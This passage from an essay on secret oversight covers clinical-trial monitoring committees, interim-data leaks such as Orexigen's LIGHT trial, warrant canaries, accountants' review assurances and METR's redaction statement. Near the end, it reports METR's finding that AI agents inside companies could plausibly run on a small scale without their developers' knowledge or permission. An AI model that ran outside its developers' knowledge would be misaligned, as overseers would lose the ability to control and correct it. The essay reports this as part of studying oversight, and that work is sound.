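These limits, called boundaries, apply to stopping a trial early because a drug works. A committee should recommend stopping for this reason only when the evidence is compelling, since an early stop can put a useless drug on the market and leaves less time to discover side effects.

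Committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The FDA accepts that this will sometimes end a trial of a safe drug by mistake, but it would be hard to justify continuing to give people a drug that seems to be killing them just to make sure. Some trials plan for a particular danger. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, for example, the monitors had a plan to detect a rise in breast cancer.

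A committee can also stop a trial for futility, when it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Suppose a trial had a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its designers hoped for, but halfway through there is no difference between the groups. Under the two-look plan above, the trial now has only about a 31% chance of showing a benefit even if the drug works as well as they hoped, and about a one in 400 chance if the drug does nothing. Many committees would recommend stopping, which spares patients a probably useless drug and saves money.

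The committee uses the boundaries as guidelines and can depart from them. If a heart drug crossed the boundary for benefit but also caused more strokes, the committee could reasonably want more data before recommending it for everybody. Continuing the trial past a benefit boundary does not raise the false-positive rate, although patients on the placebo may wait longer for a drug that works. Stopping for benefit before the results reach the boundary does raise the rate, so a committee needs a much stronger reason to do that. It may also see a danger that nobody anticipated, such as a cluster of liver failures, for which the charter has no boundary.

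### The LIGHT trial

Contrave is an obesity drug made by Orexigen, a small American company, and sold in partnership with the larger firm Takeda. The FDA wanted to know whether it increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other serious cardiovascular events. The LIGHT trial compared it with a placebo in 8,909 overweight or obese patients, according to a company announcement in BioSpace's *Orexigen Aborts Required Study For Diet Drug Contrave* (2015).

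This trial had an exception to the usual secrecy. The FDA was willing to approve Contrave on an early analysis, done after a quarter of the expected events, if it ruled out a doubling of the risk. Orexigen could use the result in its application under an agreement that limited access to the data. The drug passed, and the FDA approved it on 10 September 2014, according to PharmaLive's *Heart Benefit For Orexigen Drug Nearly Vanishes With New Data*.

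By then the company had broken the agreement. According to the statement in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*, it had given the result to a wide group of its own staff and to outside business partners. A 2015 post on NEJM's blog puts the number at more than 100 people. The FDA decided it could no longer rely on LIGHT for the next question, whether Contrave raised the risk by 40% or more, and demanded a second trial. BioWorld reports that Orexigen's chief executive told investors the agency feared even confidential sharing might eventually make the results public.

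That happened within six months. Orexigen had used the interim data to apply for a patent covering a benefit to the heart. After the patent office issued the patent, the company disclosed the data in a securities filing on 3 March 2015. *Orexigen’s Failure to Keep a Lid on it* (Terry, 2015) quotes the filing's mention of claims "related to a positive effect of Contrave on CV outcomes". Patients taking Contrave appeared to have 41% fewer cardiovascular events than those on the placebo.

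Orexigen's shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who was the trial's lead investigator, said the release was "strictly forbidden" and that neither the monitoring committee nor the executive committee had approved it. An FDA official called the results "misleading" and "unreliable".

On 12 May Nissen and his hospital, the Cleveland Clinic, published the results as they stood after half of the expected events. The apparent benefit had almost disappeared. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) gives the new totals, and subtracting the earlier totals from them gives the results for the period in between.

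| Cardiovascular events | Placebo | Contrave |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of expected events | 59 | 35 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 55 |
| Total at the halfway point | 102 | 90 |

In the second quarter, the patients taking Contrave had more events than those on the placebo. A difference of 12 in 98 events could easily be chance, so this does not show that the drug was harmful, but it does show how unreliable the first result was.

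A rough calculation shows why the early result looked so convincing. If the two groups were the same size and the drug had no effect, each event would be equally likely to happen in either group. On that assumption, the first 94 events were about 2.5 standard errors from an even split, well past the usual significance threshold of 1.96. An O'Brien–Fleming plan with four equally spaced looks at the data would require about 4.05 at this stage. By the halfway point the difference had fallen to about 0.9 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The early data were good enough to rule out a doubling of the risk, which was what the FDA had asked about, but far too weak to prove a benefit.

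The trial ended that day, and Orexigen's shares fell 14%. Nissen told NEJM that the trial's executive committee had agreed unanimously the release "made it impossible to complete" LIGHT as planned. Patients who had read that Contrave protected the heart could now get it from their own doctors, so those who suspected they were on the placebo had a good reason to leave. In TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, he said the steering committee had not wanted to stop but felt it had no choice.

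Thousands of patients had taken part in the trial, but the drug's long-term safety for the heart was still uncertain when the investigators published their report in JAMA in March 2016, according to The Hospitalist's *No LIGHT shed on CV safety of naltrexone-bupropion*. An accompanying editorial warned that another such breach could force the FDA to demand complete safety data before approving a drug, according to Caffrey's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*. Patients might then wait years longer for new medicines, including those from companies that had kept their promises.

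These accounts blame the company for the breach and do not suggest that the monitoring committee leaked anything. The firewall around the committee seems to have held, but the FDA's approval process required the interim result to be shared outside it. Once the sponsor had the result, secrecy depended on a company that could gain a valuable patent by publishing it.

### How often confidentiality fails

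There seems to be no reliable estimate of how often interim results leak. A 2017 review of 162 articles, *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, found six surveys with relevant questions, but none focused on whether committees shared results with outsiders during a trial.

In 2015, Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues asked members of two professional societies what committees should share, with whom and why (*Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, 2018). Only 371 people replied, about 12% of those invited. Their answers are useful for anyone writing a committee's charter, but the survey collected opinions about good practice, so it can't show how often people break a charter's rules.

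Individual cases are not much help either, because the known ones may be a small and unusual sample. The public learned about LIGHT because Orexigen put the data in a securities filing. If a committee member told a friend at the sponsor that a trial was going well, probably nobody else would know.

### A secret with an end date

A trial's interim results stay secret only until the trial ends, and everyone knows roughly when that will be. The end is often set by a number of events rather than a date. LIGHT, for example, measured its progress by the share of expected heart attacks, strokes and similar events that had occurred. Once a trial is over, no scientific reason remains to hide the comparison, and researchers normally publish the full results. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post summary results on a public website, usually within a year of the last main measurement,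 although some sponsors have missed the deadline.

ICH says that, where relevant, doctors should tell participants the trial's results and which treatment they received, if the participants want to know. After the trial, the FDA can ask for the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis, so it can check whether the committee overlooked a danger that was visible at the time. It recommends that sponsors keep the interim data. The public can compare the final results with the committee's advice, but doesn't normally get the minutes.

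State secrets rarely have such a clear end. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling had a legal deadline for review, but officials could let the deadline pass and keep the ruling secret. A trial sponsor can also keep bad news from the public by delaying publication, but it can't keep the trial running forever to avoid the result. The sponsor also has less opportunity than the CIA had to mislead its overseer because, if properly blinded, it doesn't know which interim results it would want to hide.

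## What the public can infer when a trial is stopped or continued

A monitoring committee's advice often becomes public while its data are still secret. A drug company usually has to tell its investors if an important trial stops early, and many companies also announce that a committee has recommended continuing. An outsider who knows the trial's rules can work out how much either announcement should change their mind.

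### A worked example

Suppose a trial follows the two-look O'Brien–Fleming plan, with limits of 2.80 standard errors halfway and 1.98 at the end. It has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of showing a benefit if the drug works as well as the trial's designers hope. Before the halfway look, outsiders think the drug is equally likely to work that well or to do nothing.

Results vary by chance around an average, and only one in ten falls more than 1.28 standard errors below it. A working drug therefore needs an average result of about 1.98 + 1.28, or 3.26, standard errors to pass the final limit of 1.98 nine times in ten. The halfway look gives the drug a small extra chance to pass, so 3.25 is enough.

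With half the data, the same benefit per patient amounts to 3.25 divided by the square root of two, or about 2.30. The halfway limit is 2.80, so even a working drug needs about 0.50 standard errors of good luck to reach it. The chance of that is about 31%. A useless drug needs luck to supply the whole 2.80, which has a chance of only about 0.26%. (The earlier figure of five false positives per 1,000 also counted useless drugs that look harmful by chance.)

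The table applies these chances to 1,000 trials of working drugs and 1,000 of useless ones.

| Announcement halfway | Drug works as hoped | Drug does nothing | Share of drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for benefit | 310 | 3 | 99% |
| Continue | 690 | 997 | 41% |

If a drug starts with a 50% chance of working, a stop for benefit raises that to about 99%, because such a stop is about 120 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one. A recommendation to continue lowers it only to about 41%, because most working drugs get the same recommendation. Investors who panic and sell because a trial did not stop early, or buy because the committee found no reason to stop, have misunderstood the trial's plan.

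These percentages depend on the starting odds. If outsiders gave the drug only a 10% chance of working, a stop for benefit would raise it to about 93% and "continue" would lower it to about 7%. The example also ignores drugs that work less well than hoped. A drug half as good as its designers wanted would stop halfway only about 5% of the time, so outsiders should expect "continue" for a modestly useful drug. Planning software can make the same calculations for other cases. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for one such program, lists the chance of stopping at each look for drugs of different strengths.

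The example assumes that the committee keeps to its limits, although it is not required to, and that outsiders know when it looked at the data. If either assumption is false, both announcements are somewhat harder to interpret.

### How a futility rule changes the meaning of "continue"

If the charter also requires the committee to stop for futility when the drug group is not ahead halfway through the trial, about 500 of the 1,000 useless drugs would stop for this reason, but only about 11 of the working ones. The committee would then recommend continuing for 680 working drugs and 497 useless ones, so that recommendation would raise the probability that the drug works to about 58%. Under the first plan, the same recommendation slightly lowered the probability.

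A stricter rule would make a decision to continue even more informative. If the committee stopped the trial whenever the drug group was less than one standard error ahead, "continue" would raise the probability to about 79%. But this rule would end the trials of about one in ten working drugs. The sponsor and the trial's doctors would also learn more about the interim results, which the committee is supposed to keep from them.

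An outsider who has not seen the futility rule can't tell which of these three meanings applies. Publishing the rule before the trial starts carries little risk, since the rule contains no results, and it lets everyone interpret the later announcement the same way.

Announcements of a pause are even harder to interpret. *Monitoring clinical trials in infectious diseases* reports that when a committee recommended pausing recruitment to a Covid-19 vaccine trial over a possible safety problem, the news caused considerable confusion about the vaccine's prospects and the "secret committee" itself. The trial later resumed. A committee may ask for a pause because one patient has fallen ill and it needs time to find out why, so a pause alone is weak evidence that a vaccine is dangerous.

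### Why early stops exaggerate the benefit

A stop for benefit is good evidence that a drug works, but the trial's estimate of the benefit is probably too high. In the worked example, a trial of a drug that works exactly as hoped stops halfway only if it has had some luck. The halfway estimates are correct when averaged across all such trials, but the trials that stop show a benefit about 50% too large on average, and those that continue show one about 22% too small.

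*The orthopaedic trauma literature*, a review of surgical trials, cites an earlier survey of 143 trials that stopped early for benefit. The trials reported a median risk reduction of 47%, and half had recorded 66 or fewer events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Some of those treatments may have been that good, but with so few events, chance could easily have made them look better than they were.

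To try to measure the exaggeration, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, across the same 63 research questions. Relative risks (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group) in the early-stopped trials were, on average, 0.71 times those in the others. For example, if the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the early-stopped trials would typically report a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

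Several statisticians replied that this gap partly reflects selection. The researchers had sorted trials by a rule that depends on the results, so trials whose results were inflated by chance were bound to end up in the early-stopped group and be missing from the comparison group. The statisticians were right that the ratio does not measure how far an early-stopped trial is from the truth, or show that stopping early misleads medicine as a whole. But a doctor who reads about one early stop is reading about a trial selected in this way, so the announced benefit is probably too large.

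*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, also expects readers to draw weaker conclusions from a trial that stopped because of its results. It asks authors to disclose who decided to stop and what role the funder played. The public often credits a monitoring committee with decisions the sponsor made, as three well-known cases illustrate.

### The hormone trial of 2002

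The Women's Health Initiative was a group of American studies sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. One of its trials gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either a placebo or a combination of the hormones estrogen and progestin. About six million American women were taking the combination at the time. The trial was due to run until 2005.

In 2000 and 2001 the monitoring board had the investigators tell participants about a small increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but it recommended continuing the trial because the numbers had not crossed the safety boundary. Fred Hutch's *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002) reports that the board reviewed data up to February 2002 on 31 May and found for the first time that breast cancer had crossed the boundary set for it. The board recommended stopping the trial. NHLBI made the decision and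 announced it on 9 July, when the investigators also published their results.

NIH's announcement, *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002), reported 26% more breast cancer among women taking the hormones, or eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. Garnet Anderson, the statistician who led the analysis, explained that the investigators had "set the bar lower" for breast cancer because it is so serious. With a lower bar, the decision to stop a trial for harm is weaker evidence of harm than a decision to stop for benefit is of benefit. In this case, though, the public could read the figures immediately instead of having to infer them from the decision.

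The board's finding about the whole trial has held up better than what officials added to it. Jacques Rossouw, the acting director of the initiative, said that the adverse effects applied to women of all ages. Most of the participants had started hormones long after menopause, and later analyses suggested that the risks might be different for younger women, according to the review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. The board had recommended stopping one trial but had not ruled on whether a 50-year-old should take hormones for hot flushes.

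A separate trial of estrogen alone continued in 2002 because its balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain, so the public could not infer from its continuation that estrogen was safe. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that the NIH later ended that trial early as well, because the hormone increased strokes and did not protect the heart.

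### Torcetrapib in 2006

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug meant to prevent heart disease by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients took either torcetrapib with Lipitor, an established cholesterol drug, or Lipitor alone. The monitoring board reviewed major events every month. On 1 December 2006 it counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking Lipitor alone, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

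The board recommended ending ILLUMINATE. Pfizer learned of this on 2 December and, the same day, stopped every torcetrapib trial and abandoned the drug. Philip Barter, who chaired ILLUMINATE's steering committee, said he and his colleagues were "very surprised".

PharmaTimes' *Pfizer faces share price collapse as torcetrapib is terminated* (2006) reports that Pfizer held an upbeat meeting for financial analysts two days before the termination. If an intelligence agency had been that cheerful two days before a damaging report, outsiders would reasonably have suspected it of hiding something. But the trial data were kept secret from Pfizer too, so its optimism was probably sincere and was no evidence that the drug was safe.

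The warning held up. By the time the investigators published the full results in 2007, the count had risen to 93 deaths against 59.

### Aducanumab in 2019

In March 2019, Biogen and its Japanese partner Eisai decided to stop EMERGE and ENGAGE, two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. An independent committee's futility analysis had indicated that the trials were unlikely to meet their main goal. The companies said that safety was not the reason for stopping (Biogen, 2019).

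In October Biogen reversed its position and announced that it planned to apply for approval. The futility analysis had used results available in December 2018, and more patients had finished treatment since. Biogen said that with the extra data, EMERGE had met its main goal at the high dose, although ENGAGE had not.

The committee's forecast was therefore wrong for one of the two trials. This was partly because the rule it had to apply used the combined results of both trials to predict the outcome of each. That method works well if the drug performs similarly in both trials, but here it did not. Still, the reversal did not show that the drug worked. Two nearly identical trials had produced conflicting results, and stopping them early had left the evidence incomplete. Biogen had also seen the results by treatment group before it proposed its new interpretation, so that interpretation lacked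 the protection of an analysis agreed in advance.

The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 against the advice of its outside experts, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Outsiders who heard the trials called "futile" in March 2019 could reasonably conclude that the drug was unlikely to succeed, but not that the trials had proved it useless.

### AstraZeneca's press release

In those cases the sponsor announced the committee's findings, and the committee did not publicly object. In March 2021, however, a monitoring board objected to a sponsor's announcement, and the public learned of the objection within a day.

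AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford developed a Covid-19 vaccine, which AstraZeneca was testing on about 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. The trial's 11-member oversight board included statisticians, doctors and ethicists. *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted by The Nation Thailand, describes weeks of discussion between the board and the company. Data collected up to 17 February gave an efficacy of 79%, meaning 79% fewer symptomatic infections than with the placebo. The board considered that figure "unstable" because doctors had not yet decided whether many suspected infections were really Covid-19.

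By 16 March the figure was 75%. The board agreed to release the data to the company but strongly recommended that it settle 33 outstanding cases, which could bring the figure down to 69%.

On Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca published *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021), which gave the efficacy as 79%. Late that day the board wrote to the company and two government bodies. It called the data outdated and potentially misleading, and complained that AstraZeneca had chosen the figure "most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one.

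One of the two bodies was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), another part of the NIH, which issued a public statement overnight. According to Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, the institute passed on the board's concern that the company "may have included outdated information" and urged it to publish up-to-date figures quickly. The statement gave no figure of its own, but newspapers soon obtained the letter, which gave one.

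Bloomberg Businessweek reported the company's side. Mene Pangalos, who led its drug research, woke at about five in the morning to a call from his chief executive asking what was happening. Nobody had first contacted the company to discuss the board's concerns. People familiar with the discussions said the board had approved the interim analysis the previous Friday, based on 141 confirmed infections. The company had looked at the later cases, decided they would hardly change the result, and not mentioned them.

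Staff then rushed to review 49 more cases, a job that normally takes weeks. On 25 March, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) put efficacy at 76%. The estimate for people aged 65 and over rose from 80% to 85%. This time the company also disclosed that 14 possible cases were still unresolved. The trial's journal report that September gave a final efficacy of 74%.

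AstraZeneca had a reasonable defence. It had planned the interim analysis before seeing any results, and researchers normally keep to a planned cut-off date to avoid picking a flattering number. The three-point fall could also easily have been due to chance. But when the company published, it knew that fuller data existed and that the board expected a lower figure, and it could have said so in one more sentence of the press release. The board's range of 69% to 75% was slightly too low for the 76% figure but included the final 74%, so its warning was sound. However, its tone suggested a bigger error than the company had made.

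The correction also risked damaging confidence in vaccines. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary" and asked what effect it would have on that confidence. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said on the day that the vaccine was very likely a good one, and a week later that he had not questioned the data at all. People who had seen only the first headlines may have thought the vaccine had a much more serious problem than it did.

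### How the board's objection reached the public

David DeMets, a statistician with nearly 50 years of experience on such committees, told the Post it was "very uncommon" for one to challenge a press release. Stephen Evans, a specialist in drug safety, said committees do sometimes disagree with investigators, but usually in private. A committee that is appointed by a company and reports only to it has little choice but to keep its disagreements private.

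By contrast, the NIH had appointed this board to monitor all the federally supported Covid-19 vaccine trials under a single charter. NIAID's policy lets the institute organise the board for a trial it funds, even when someone else is the sponsor. Members could have no financial ties to companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, and NIAID offered them $200 a meeting, so AstraZeneca had no fees or future appointments to withhold. The board normally kept its members' names confidential to protect them from outside pressure, although ProPublica identified a few.

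The board's letters also went to organizations other than the company. Slides by the statistician Ellenberg (2021) show that the board reported to a three-member oversight group for each trial. For this trial, the members were AstraZeneca, NIAID and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a federal agency that funds medicines for emergencies. AstraZeneca could not stop the other two from speaking.

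NIAID made the objection public; the board itself published nothing. Fauci said in an interview quoted by IFLScience that, having seen the letter, "we could not just let it go unanswered". He also worried that people might later accuse the institute of a cover-up. The company had already announced its results, so there was little confidential information left to protect. An objection in the middle of the trial would have been much harder to publish without revealing interim data.

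The public correction thus depended on an official outside the company who received the board's letter and was free to act on it. No known rule required NIAID to act. Another director might have preferred to settle the matter quietly, because the US government had ordered 300 million doses of the vaccine.

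## Warrant canaries and statements of negative assurance

AstraZeneca's monitoring board had an ally in a federal institute that was free to publish its objection. An overseer without such an ally can still arrange in advance for its silence to mean something. Internet companies have tried this with warrant canaries. Accountants use a cautious statement called negative assurance, in which a reviewer reports finding nothing wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, attached a similar statement to its report on four AI companies in May 2026.

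### How a warrant canary works

The FBI can demand customer records from an internet company with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and usually comes with a gag order. The Calyx Institute's *Our new project* defines a warrant canary as a regularly published statement that a company has not received such a demand. The name refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

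A company has to start a warrant canary before it receives a secret order. For example, it might publish the sentence "We have never received a national security letter" every quarter. If a letter then arrives with a gag order, the company can't announce it, so it leaves the sentence out of its next report. Readers who compare the two reports can infer that a letter has come. They know beforehand what to look for, whereas Senators Wyden and Udall had to improvise their hints about secret law.

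Warrant canaries rely on the legal theory that a government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a lie. American courts often enforce gag orders, but the First Amendment makes it much harder to force people to speak. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools could not make pupils salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not make a driver display the state motto on his number plate. When Canary Watch, a project that monitored canaries, launched, its organisers said they knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech, according to the launch notice reposted by beSpacific. They also acknowledged that no court had yet addressed canaries.

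No known public ruling has settled the question since. A test case would need a company under a gag order and a government willing to punish it for staying silent, and much of the case would probably be secret. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, dismissed canaries as a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges. The objection is serious because a company that plans its silence so that readers will understand it is deliberately communicating the forbidden fact. A judge might treat that as a breach of the gag order without requiring the company to lie.

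### What readers learned from missing canaries

In November 2013 Apple announced that it had never received an order for user data under the Patriot Act. It was the first major company to make such a statement, according to the newsletter post *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. About a year later the news site GigaOm reported that the statement had disappeared. Apple may have received an order, or it may have adopted a new format because the Justice Department had changed the rules for reporting these demands in January 2014.

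Reddit's canary disappeared from its transparency report in the spring of 2016. Schneier, a security expert, stated as fact that the company had received a national security letter. This was a reasonable inference, but Reddit's chief executive told users only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Schneier also pointed out that the news was of little use even if true. A letter can affect one user or millions, and outsiders could not tell how many this one affected or whether Reddit was fighting it.

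Canary Watch closed soon afterwards, a year after it began. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had run it with four partners, and its list had grown from 11 canaries to almost 70. The partners said that no government order had forced them to stop and that the project had achieved its goals. But their account of the year seems mostly to give reasons to distrust canaries.

Companies often updated their canaries days or weeks late, or not at all. Some canaries disappeared and came back unchanged. Others moved to a new web address or changed slightly in wording, and a few disappeared along with the whole website. Almost every canary had its own format, and the schedules ranged from daily to yearly. This made automatic monitoring difficult, and the project had many false alarms.

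A missing canary is weaker evidence of a secret order when companies often drop their canaries for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 companies publish yearly canaries, and 20 of them receive secret orders and let their canaries lapse. Another 10 have received no order but remove theirs as a precaution on their lawyers' advice, and 50 more forget to update theirs. Only 20 of the 80 missing canaries, or 25%, result from an order. If only five companies had forgotten, the share would be 20 of 35, or 57%.

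Cautious lawyers may also advise a company to leave up a canary that is no longer true, because they fear that removing it would break the gag order. Readers who trust that canary are worse off than if the company had never published one.

### Bands in America and a ban in Australia

Starting in July 2013, the image-sharing site Pinterest reported "National Security: 0" every quarter. In 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports with the figure "0–249". American rules let companies that have received national security demands report them in bands of 250, so the switch strongly suggested that Pinterest had received at least one. EFF thought so too, but warned that readers could not be certain what any such change meant while the gag orders remained in force.

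Because the bands start at zero, a company that has received no demands can look the same as one that has received hundreds. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) illustrates this with the wider band of 0–499, which Twitter would have had to use whether it had received 20 letters or 498. Pinterest's switch to a band was informative only because it had previously reported an exact zero.

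Twitter sued in 2014 for permission to publish more precise totals for the second half of 2013, which the FBI had classified. On 6 March 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government, as Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023) summarises. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the government "may not fend off every First Amendment challenge by invoking national security" (quoted by First Amendment Watch), but he held that this restriction was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

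The ruling concerned numbers that Twitter wanted to publish, so it did not decide whether a company may stop publishing a canary. As EFF explains in a critical commentary, the judges gave transparency reports less protection because the information in them comes from a company's involvement in the government's own classified work. The information a canary conveys also comes from that involvement, so the court's reasoning looks unfavorable to canaries.

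Australia has gone further and outlawed canaries for one type of warrant. A 2015 law lets agencies obtain a warrant to search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The law expressly makes it a crime to disclose either that such a warrant exists or that one does not, so a newspaper cannot lawfully publish a statement that there is no such warrant.

### What an accountant means by "nothing has come to our attention"

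A company that publishes accounts can pay for a full audit or a cheaper check called a review. *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, prescribes the wording of a clean review. The accountant reports that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are materially wrong. An auditor instead gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated.

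In accounting, an audit gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. They differ in how much risk the accountant may take of approving accounts that are materially wrong. An auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, while a reviewer may accept more risk but must still do enough work to give readers meaningfully more confidence. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026), a draft on reviews of interim results, keeps this distinction.

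Suppose a furniture shop's profits have doubled while its sales have stayed flat. A reviewer will notice the mismatch and ask the manager to explain it. An auditor would normally also check some of the sofas in the warehouse or confirm the shop's balance with its bank. A reviewer does much less of this testing and must state in the report that the work was substantially less than an audit.

Under the standard, an accountant must do substantial work before writing "nothing has come to our attention." Before starting, the accountant must get management's agreement to provide all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to staff. The accountant must learn how the business works and examine every material item. If something looks wrong, the accountant must investigate until able to conclude either that the accounts are probably sound or that they are materially wrong.

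Management must also state in writing that it has handed over all relevant information. If it refuses, the accountant must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. When the missing evidence affects only part of the accounts, the accountant can give a qualified conclusion, which begins "except for" and explains the gap. The accountant dates and signs the final report, and must keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand what was done and why.

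The accounts can still be wrong. Managers can lie in writing, and the company usually pays the accountant. But a reader knows roughly what work the accountant did before using those words, and what the accountant should have written if management had blocked that work.

Accountants also have agreed rules to check accounts against. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for reviewing subjects other than accounts, likewise assumes that the reviewer has criteria for judging whatever is under review. AI safety has few settled criteria, so a reviewer who found "nothing wrong" at an AI company would also need to explain what would have counted as wrong.

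### METR's redaction statement

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and then decided how much of it METR could publish. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could run without their developers' knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not make the operation very hard to stop.

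At the top of the report, METR stated that, except where it explicitly noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company. This gives readers some reassurance, because the companies had no right to approve the report itself and METR could have refused to include the statement or qualified it. If a company had removed evidence that decided METR's conclusion, METR would have had to disclose this in the report or publish a false statement.

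METR's reassurance covers only what METR saw. If a company never showed METR an embarrassing test result, METR's statement would still be true, because withholding a result is not redacting it. Accountants face the same problem, so the review standard requires managers to declare in writing that they have handed everything over. METR's summary mentions no such declaration from the companies.

"Important to our conclusions" is also a narrow test, and METR itself decided what met it. METR admits that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it did not count these as important. That may have been right for a report about rogue agents, but the removed details might have mattered to a reader who wanted to know, for example, how closely one company monitored its staff's use of AI.

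Besides redactions, METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a company's redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. A company could have left the project without public mention if it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. The statement refers to "participating companies", so readers cannot tell from it whether any company dropped out.

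METR disclosed all these limits itself, and few of the overseers in the earlier cases were as open about their own compromises. A reader who reads METR's notes can judge the statement fairly, but someone who reads only the sentence at the top would probably think METR promised more than it did.

If the statement were missing from METR's next report, readers could not be sure why, so a qualified statement would be a much clearer warning. A company might have removed something important and METR could not say so, or the companies might have redacted nothing and METR saw no need for the sentence. METR has also handled redactions differently from one report to the next. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato replied for METR in an online forum, listing the kinds of material it had redacted and saying that none of them affected the conclusions. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's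 unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and discussed the redactions in the body of its findings (METR, 2026).

### A canary for former OpenAI staff

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) applied the idea of the canary to people bound by private contracts. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to take back their shares, often worth millions of dollars, if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who had since moved to jobs in AI policy or safety testing. When it was published in May 2024, OpenAI had begun to release people from the promise, but only five had said publicly that they had been released.

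*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited former employees who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous. This differs from a warrant canary because most of the silent people had never made a statement they could withdraw. They might have been under a gag, or they might never have seen the post. One released employee commented on the post that they had kept quiet because the duty to conceal the agreement still seemed to apply, and that they had to ask OpenAI for permission to mention it.

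Another commenter noticed that the legal theory is weaker against private contracts. The First Amendment limits what the government can make people say, but a private contract can require speech, so a future agreement could oblige departing staff to keep a reassuring statement online. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to lie, but few former employees would want to risk their savings by challenging the agreement.

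A third commenter, who had also signed the agreement, suggested a different arrangement, crediting it to "Paul", apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and its employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them. The commenter thought this would suit promises to pause development at a dangerous level of capability. An employee's correction would give readers much more information than a missing sentence. But anonymous staff could be mistaken or malicious, and in a small team the company might easily guess who had written the correction.

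### A statement whose absence would mean something

Suppose an AI company lets an outside reviewer read its secret safety records. Before the review starts, both sides publish the exact sentence the reviewer will sign if it is true, such as "The company removed nothing from this report that would change my conclusions." If the wording later differs, readers can infer that the change is probably deliberate and not just an edit for style.

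The dates also have to be fixed, say 1 March and 1 September, and should not depend on when the company launches a product or approves the report. Otherwise the company could indefinitely postpone a report that omits the assurance. If the review is late, the reviewer should say so on the due date, so that nobody mistakes the delay for a warning.

A named person should sign each statement. Someone who signs regularly knows when the next statement is due and risks their professional reputation by signing a false one. The agreement should also name a deputy in case that person falls ill or changes jobs.

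Most importantly, the reviewer must be free to withhold the statement. The contract should say that withholding it does not breach any duty of confidentiality or affect the fee, and this clause should be public. Without the clause, the reviewer, like the dam engineer, would have to sign regardless of what the review found.

Each company also needs its own statement. METR gave a single statement covering all four companies, so if METR had left it out, suspicion would have fallen on all of them, as it did on all 338 members of Canada's House of Commons.

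Companies can fairly object that a missing signature could alarm customers and investors over a minor dispute, and that they could not defend themselves without revealing the secret. Accountants already use a partial solution, the "except for" conclusion. A reviewer could sign with an exception for, say, "the results of one security test", so readers would know roughly where the problem lies without learning the results.

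## State classification and commercial confidentiality compared

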